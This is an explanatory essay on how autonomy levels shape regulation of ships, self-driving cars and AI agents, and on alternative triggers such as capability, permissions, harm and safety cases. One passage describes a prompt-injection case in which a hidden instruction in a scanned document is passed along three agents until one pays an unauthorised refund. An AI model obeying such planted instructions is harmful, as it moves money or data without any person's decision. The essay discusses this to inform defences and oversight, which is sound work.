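The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, used its own scale of four degrees when it began reviewing its treaties for autonomous ships in 2018. At the first degree, seafarers are on board and some processes are automated. At the second, people elsewhere control the ship, but seafarers are still aboard. At the third, they control it with nobody aboard. At the fourth, the ship makes its own decisions.

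These degrees combine where the people are with who makes the decisions, so a ship with a lower degree can be more automated than one with a higher degree. A first-degree ship could plot its own course and avoid other vessels while its crew watched, whereas a third-degree ship could have almost no automation if somebody on shore steered it all the way by video link.

The IMO also recognised that a ship could operate at more than one degree during a single voyage. A cargo ship might leave harbour with its crew steering, cross open water under the control of a shore station, and avoid fishing boats by itself at night. A duty that applied to "third-degree ships" would start and stop during the trip.

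The degrees were useful for the review, which had to find treaty rules that assumed a crew on the bridge. A rule about keeping a lookout raises different problems depending on whether the lookout is a person on board, a person on shore or a computer. The IMO's drafts of the code, however, moved towards describing each ship's functions, its modes of operation and the conditions in which it can use each mode. They also kept a human master responsible for every ship, though the master need not be on board. In 2025 the IMO set a timetable to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and, after several years of experience, bring a mandatory one into force in 2032.

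This is close to the US Defense Science Board's 2012 advice to ask who does what in each phase of a mission. That advice is easier to follow at sea than on the road, because regulators can examine the plans for each large ship, whereas a carmaker may sell a million copies of a system to people who will never read a description of its modes.

### The case for levels in law

Levels give lawmakers a shared vocabulary, and even the rules that dropped the numbers use the concepts behind them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation welcomed the consistency of the UN's definitions of the dynamic driving task, the operational domain and an automated driving system with established standards such as J3016. Without such standards, governments would first have had to agree on what "driving" means.

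A level can also tell people their duties in advance. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as an obligation to drive carefully. A speed limit is crude, but drivers know whether they are breaking it. "Level 3 cars must monitor the driver's readiness" is similarly clear, while "the car must be as safe as a competent driver" leaves a small company guessing how much evidence it needs. Courts also need levels with fixed meanings to protect buyers who are misled about a vehicle's level of automation. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance in September 2026 that provides remedies for such buyers.

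The best argument for attaching duties to a level concerns the boundary between Levels 2 and 3, above which a person no longer has to watch the road. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring clubs, describes this as the difference between systems that help people drive and systems that drive for them. The FIA wants drivers to understand that difference, and does not want responsibility to pass to the user while the system is driving.

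The law is right to distinguish between cars that need the driver to watch the road and cars that don't. It would be unfair to prosecute drivers for missing a red light after telling them they could watch a film, and dangerous to let them watch one when the car needs them to see the light. Lawmakers who removed every level would still have to make this distinction, as Britain did when it wrote its self-driving test.

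But the argument supports only one or two boundaries, not six levels, and it doesn't justify making duties steadily heavier as the level rises. It also works better for deciding who is responsible than how much scrutiny a system needs, since systems at the lower level may account for most of the public's exposure.

### One boundary or two?

The rules fall into two groups, those that use the level numbers and those that describe the person's role.

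| Rule | What triggers the duties | Use of SAE levels |
|---|---|---|
| California's permits | The car can drive without a person controlling or monitoring it | The DMV names Levels 3 to 5 |
| US crash reporting | A reportable crash, with different thresholds for supervised and automated systems | Level 2 named |
| UN Regulation 171 | The system assists with steering and speed | Level 2 named in the introduction |
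| China's GB 44721-2026 | The system is at Level 3 or 4 | The levels define the scope |
| UN Regulation 185 | The system does all the driving | Replaced by two types of feature |
| Britain's 2024 Act | No person has to monitor the driving | None |

All six distinguish systems that a person must watch from those that drive by themselves, so the newer rules have kept the scale's most important boundary. But the UN, Britain and China have three classes rather than two: cars that a person must watch, cars that need somebody ready to take over, and cars that need neither.

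The UN and British rules leave out most of the rest of the level scale. The difference between Levels 4 and 5 has no effect in either set of rules, because both regulate a feature within stated conditions. Manufacturers also don't have to move through the three classes in order. A manufacturer can seek UN approval for a car that needs no fallback user without having sold one that does, which fits Waymo's history better than a roadmap from Level 2 to Level 5.

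Regulators still require steps of another kind. California separates testing with a driver, testing without one and public deployment. The Chinese city of Jiangmen requires a minimum amount of testing and demonstration before a company can charge passengers, and at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. Shanghai's rules of October 2026 start at one officer per vehicle and, even with special approval, allow no fewer than one for every three vehicles. Each company's system moves through these steps as evidence about it accumulates. The steps resemble the gradual approval of automatic landing and do not assume that the whole industry will pass through Level 3.

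The remaining boundary, between assisted and automated driving, could still cause trouble within a single journey. A car might drive itself along a motorway and then change to assisted driving at the exit, where the person must watch again. Someone who missed the change would not supervise the car because they would think it was still driving itself. The UN working group listed such transitions as unfinished business, and GlobalAutoRegs shows them on the agenda for its meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. The agenda also includes SAE's new edition of J3016, so the levels will continue to influence rules that no longer use their numbers.

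## What rules for AI agents could attach duties to

Transport regulators kept one boundary from the autonomy levels, between systems that a person must watch and systems that nobody has to watch. That boundary is harder to apply to AI agents, because a user may stop watching one and start again several times in a morning. Lawmakers and companies could instead attach duties to what an agent can do, what it is allowed to do, how much harm an action could cause, or the evidence that it is safe for a particular job.

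A good trigger should track harm, so that dangerous uses carry more duties than harmless ones. An outsider should be able to verify whether it applies. It should also be hard to escape by relabelling, as Uber tried to do when it told California that its self-driving cars were not autonomous. The table rates the five triggers on these three tests.

| Trigger | Tracks harm? | Verifiable by an outsider? | Hard to escape by relabelling? |
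|---|---|---|---|
| Declared autonomy level | Weakly | Partly | No |
| Measured capability | Well for extreme risks, poorly for everyday ones | Yes, with access to the model | Yes |
| Permissions granted | Fairly well | Yes, from access records | Mostly |
| Possible harm of the action | Best | Partly, because severity is a judgement | Mostly, if related actions count together |
| Safety case for the use | Well, if the reviewer is competent | Yes, but slowly | Mostly |

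### Certificates for an autonomy level

Feng and colleagues propose replacing the developer's own statement of an agent's autonomy level with an independent "autonomy certificate". It would state the highest level at which the agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment.

To get an autonomy certificate, a developer would give a certifier a working copy of the agent for private testing, along with an "autonomy case", which resembles a safety case but argues that the agent never exceeds a certain level. The certifier could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. It would run its own tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for a better agent or better evidence. If the agent's tools or environment changed, the developer would repeat the process, though a minor change could get a quicker review.

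This would improve on J3016, under which no test can establish a level. But certifiers would need new tests that measure how much an agent involves its user. Lassiter and Bent point out that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs.

Even an accurate certificate of an agent's autonomy level might be a poor guide to the harm it could do. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself (Level 5) with one that needs a user's approval first (Level 4). They argue that the risks are similar if the user can approve with a simple click. They were criticizing pass-or-fail capability tests, but their argument is also a reason against lighter duties for Level 4 agents.

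A developer could exploit the similarity by adding an approval button to a Level 5 agent. The certifier can check that the button works, but not whether an employee will read each request before pressing it. Users of Claude Code approve more than 90% of its requests.

### Capability thresholds

Leading developers' safety frameworks attach duties to what a model can do. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic committed to strengthening its safeguards if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's framework also treated the ability to complete certain long tasks alone as a sign of risk, according to Feng and colleagues.

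European law has a similar trigger for the general-purpose models that most agents run on. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it is classed as a "systemic risk". If it is, its provider must manage the model's risks, including those from its use in agents.

It makes sense to attach duties to capability when the danger comes from the model itself. If a model could greatly speed up the development of more powerful AI, it would matter little whether customers had to approve its actions. A developer could not change the model's test scores by renaming the product, and an outside evaluator could check them, although developers usually choose and run the tests themselves.

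An agent's capability is a poor predictor of everyday harm. An agent far below every capability threshold can still delete a firm's customer records if somebody gives it the password.

### Permission to act

*Separating Capability from Permission*, by engineers at the oil company ExxonMobil, uses an agent's capability only to set an upper limit on its autonomy. Reviewers first rate what the agent can do, from C1 to C5, and the rating determines the highest level of autonomy they may allow, from A1 to A5. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether people could reverse the agent's actions, and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower level. If it is too high even at A1, where a person starts every task, the team has to redesign the application.

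The engineers expect most real applications to stay at A1 to A3. At A3 an agent acts under supervision, and each action needs a person's approval, a way to undo it or some other means of limiting the damage. A coding agent that saves its changes in version control can meet that condition because programmers can restore the old version, but an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant cannot rely on undoing them.

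The level numbers would still be an awkward basis for legal duties. An A1 agent carries out small tasks on command, while an A2 agent only gives advice, so the agent with the higher number does less. ExxonMobil's reviewers can allow for this because they assess the risk of each application, but a law that automatically put heavier duties on A2 than on A1 would make little sense.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (November 2026) separates the two ideas further. Its levels describe how independently an agent may proceed, and separate permissions cover which actions it may take part in, so even an agent that can only propose payments may have a limit on how much it can propose.

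Singapore has built its official guidance around a similar distinction. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, separates an agent's "action-space" (the systems it can reach and what it can do there) from its autonomy. It recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, and never more authority than the person who delegates to it has. It also recommends access controls over written instructions, because an agent may disregard an instruction but cannot use a blocked tool.

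Singapore's government launched the guidance in January 2026, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

Permissions are easy to verify. An auditor can test whether a payment credential works and check who issued it. The main weakness of basing duties on permissions is that individually harmless permissions can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read files and send email can leak the files. Browser access alone lets an agent do almost anything a person can do online.

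Permissions can also grow as agents pass work to each other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes an Indian revenue office with three agents that handle citizens' complaints. A citizen submits a scanned document containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund of 5,000 rupees. The first agent includes the instruction in its summary, the second treats it as part of the file, and the third has the power to pay the refund, though no human has decided to issue it.

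Their remedy is that each agent may pass on only the authority it already has, and the system checks every action against the authority of the agent taking it. Suppose there is an 8% chance at each handoff that an agent asks for more authority than it should. Without checks, the chance that the final action exceeds the original authority after *k* handoffs is

1 − (1 − 0.08)^*k*

which is 22% after three handoffs and 49% after eight. If the system refuses 95% of the excessive requests, the figure after eight handoffs falls to about 3%. A final check that stops 90% of the remaining bad actions reduces it to 0.3%.

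The percentages are invented, and the formula assumes that mistakes at different handoffs are independent. A single attacker could easily make that assumption false. Permission checks also don't catch an agent that misunderstands the task but stays within its authority.

### The possible harm of an action

In IMDA's guidance, an agent's autonomy affects how likely a mistake is, but other factors determine how bad it would be. They include whether the agent can see sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse the change. IMDA suggests human approval before actions such as deleting data permanently, sending messages and making payments.

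One case study is Dayos, a software company that scored each kind of IT request by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Dayos used the scores to sort the requests into three tiers.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, status inquiries | Complete them with the user's confirmation; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
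| 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Releases of live software, security changes | Nothing |

Here a single agent has three degrees of autonomy, depending on the job. The scores still depend on judgement. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, but an impostor who got one could read an employee's email before anyone reversed the reset.

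Darapaneni and colleagues also want organisations to choose autonomy separately for each class of task, at the point where expected harm and the cost of review balance. A simple version of that rule is that a human check is worth making when

*p* × *L* × *c* > *r*

where *p* is the chance of a mistake, *L* is the loss it would cause, *c* is the share of mistakes the reviewer catches and *r* is the cost of the review.

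The EU's AI Act also ties duties to harm, but by type of use rather than by individual action. It defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", so autonomy helps determine whether the Act applies. The Act has no separate category for agents, and most of its heavier duties depend on what the provider intends the system to do. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, or if it is meant for a listed use in areas such as hiring, education, policing or access to essential services.

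The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), open for consultation until 23 July, would not let a provider avoid high-risk status with a disclaimer if its advertising promoted high-risk uses. Nor could a provider avoid that status simply by adding "a requirement for human involvement" to the system, according to a passage quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system?* (2026). An argument like Uber's, that a human monitor took its cars outside the rules, would therefore fail. The human's role could still help a provider show that its system does only narrow or preparatory work, which can qualify for an exemption.

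Splitting the work between several agents would not help much either. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that linked agents with a combined high-risk purpose would count as one system, though Freshfields, another law firm, notes an exception for separable parts that do only procedural or preparatory work. The guidelines will not bind the courts. The high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

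### One afternoon under five rules

Suppose a small online retailer has one agent. In one afternoon it drafts 40 replies to customers, pays 12 invoices and changes the software that runs the live checkout page. It contacts the owner only when it is stuck or needs approval for something important, so it is at Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The table shows what each trigger might require.

| Trigger | Drafting email | Paying invoices | Changing live software |
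|---|---|---|---|
| Declared level | A Level 4 certificate | The same certificate | The same certificate |
| Measured capability | Nothing, if the model is below the threshold | Nothing | Nothing |
| Permissions granted | Access to customers' messages, but no power to send replies | Payments only to known suppliers, up to a daily limit | Access to a test copy, with temporary access to the live site for an approved release |
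| Possible harm | No check until someone wants to send a reply | A person checks large payments and new bank details | A person approves the release, or makes it |
| Safety case | Probably not worth the cost | Evidence that the agent rejects fake invoices and altered bank details | Evidence that tests catch faulty changes and staff can quickly restore the old version |

The first two triggers impose the same duties on an unsent draft as on a change that could stop the shop taking orders. The other three distinguish between the jobs, but somebody has to describe each job.

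The rule for checking payments can be exact. Suppose the agent pays one invoice in 500 wrongly and the firm loses the whole amount each time. An employee paid $60 an hour spends two minutes on a check, which costs $2, and catches 90% of the mistakes. Checking a $3,000 invoice prevents an average loss of $5.40, while checking a $100 invoice prevents an average loss of 18 cents. Checking is therefore worthwhile for invoices above about $1,100.

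Darapaneni and colleagues would be stricter in practice. They want a person to review irreversible actions first, and they count payments as irreversible because the recipient has still had the money, even if the firm later gets it back. Reviewing every payment is simpler, but by this calculation the retailer would waste money reviewing small ones.

A fixed limit also creates an incentive to stay just below it, as the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 did for carmakers. A fraudulent supplier could split a $3,000 invoice into three. The firm can prevent this by applying the limit to the total paid to each supplier, including payments made by other agents.

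Probably none of the afternoon's work would count as high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's high-risk rules protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so they might not cover a payment that bankrupted the shop. That would change if the agent's emails rejected job applicants. It could also change if the provider advertised the agent as suitable for almost any work, because under the draft guidelines its intended purpose would then include high-risk uses.

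The invoices would get the closest scrutiny under a safety case. The retailer, or more likely the company that sold it the agent, might claim that no payment goes to a new bank account until someone has phoned the supplier. A reviewer could ask where the agent gets the phone number. If it comes from the invoice, a fraudster could have put it there. The other triggers might not expose that mistake.

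### Rules that wait for a level

If lawmakers had decided in 2024 to regulate agents once they became fully autonomous, the definition they chose would have determined whether the rules applied to a research system that plays Minecraft or to no agent yet. Meanwhile, companies were letting agents release fixes to live web applications, and consumers were starting to let agents buy things.

A rule that applies only from a high autonomy level can take effect too late, because agents can be used in risky ways at lower levels. The retailer's agent can pay a fraudster at Level 4, or at Level 1 if the owner tells it to pay the wrong invoice. The rule may also never take effect, because developers partly choose how autonomous an agent is. If duties began at Level 5, developers could keep agents at Level 4 permanently by retaining one approval step. Lowering the threshold would cover more of the dangerous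 agents, but also many that only summarise documents.

This argument is strong against waiting for a system to reach an autonomy level before imposing duties, but weaker against capability thresholds. Developers can test a model before releasing it, and some risks are too extreme to address only after the first harmful use. Duties tied to those thresholds can still come too late if the tests miss an ability, or if a modestly capable model gets access to something important.

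Defenders of fixed levels can reply that such levels are predictable and quick to apply. ExxonMobil's engineers wanted levels that different reviewers would apply consistently, that would not become obsolete with each new model, and that lawyers and risk managers could understand. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees and another of IMDA's case studies, uses five levels of agency to decide how much review an agent needs. Agents at the lowest levels get a quick check, while those at the highest may need a review of their technical design. This takes far less time than examining every agent from scratch.

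They can also argue that a threshold set in advance is hard to renegotiate under pressure. When a product is ready and a competitor is about to launch, almost any company can find a reason why its own case is special. A written limit makes that harder, but such limits have a mixed record. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Legal thresholds should be firmer, but in May 2026, less than three months before the AI Act's duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to start, the EU agreed to postpone them by 16 months.

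Case-by-case review also favours large firms. If a safety case costs $60,000, a company with 3,000 customers can recover the cost by charging each $20, while a start-up with 30 customers would have to charge each $2,000. Reviewers may also be scarce, and the start-up could run out of money while it waits for one.

These replies are good reasons for fixed thresholds, but they do not show that the thresholds should be autonomy levels. "A person must approve any payment over $1,000 to a new recipient" is as predictable as "Level 4 agents need a certificate", and an auditor can check it from bank records. It also applies from the first day an agent can make payments. Regulators could reserve safety cases for uses where a mistake might kill someone or disrupt essential services, which would spare most small firms the cost.

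Somebody would have to write such limits for each kind of work and keep them up to date, whereas a five-level scale has to be written only once. The AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring the European Commission to review the list of high-risk uses every year and allowing it to add new ones without new legislation.
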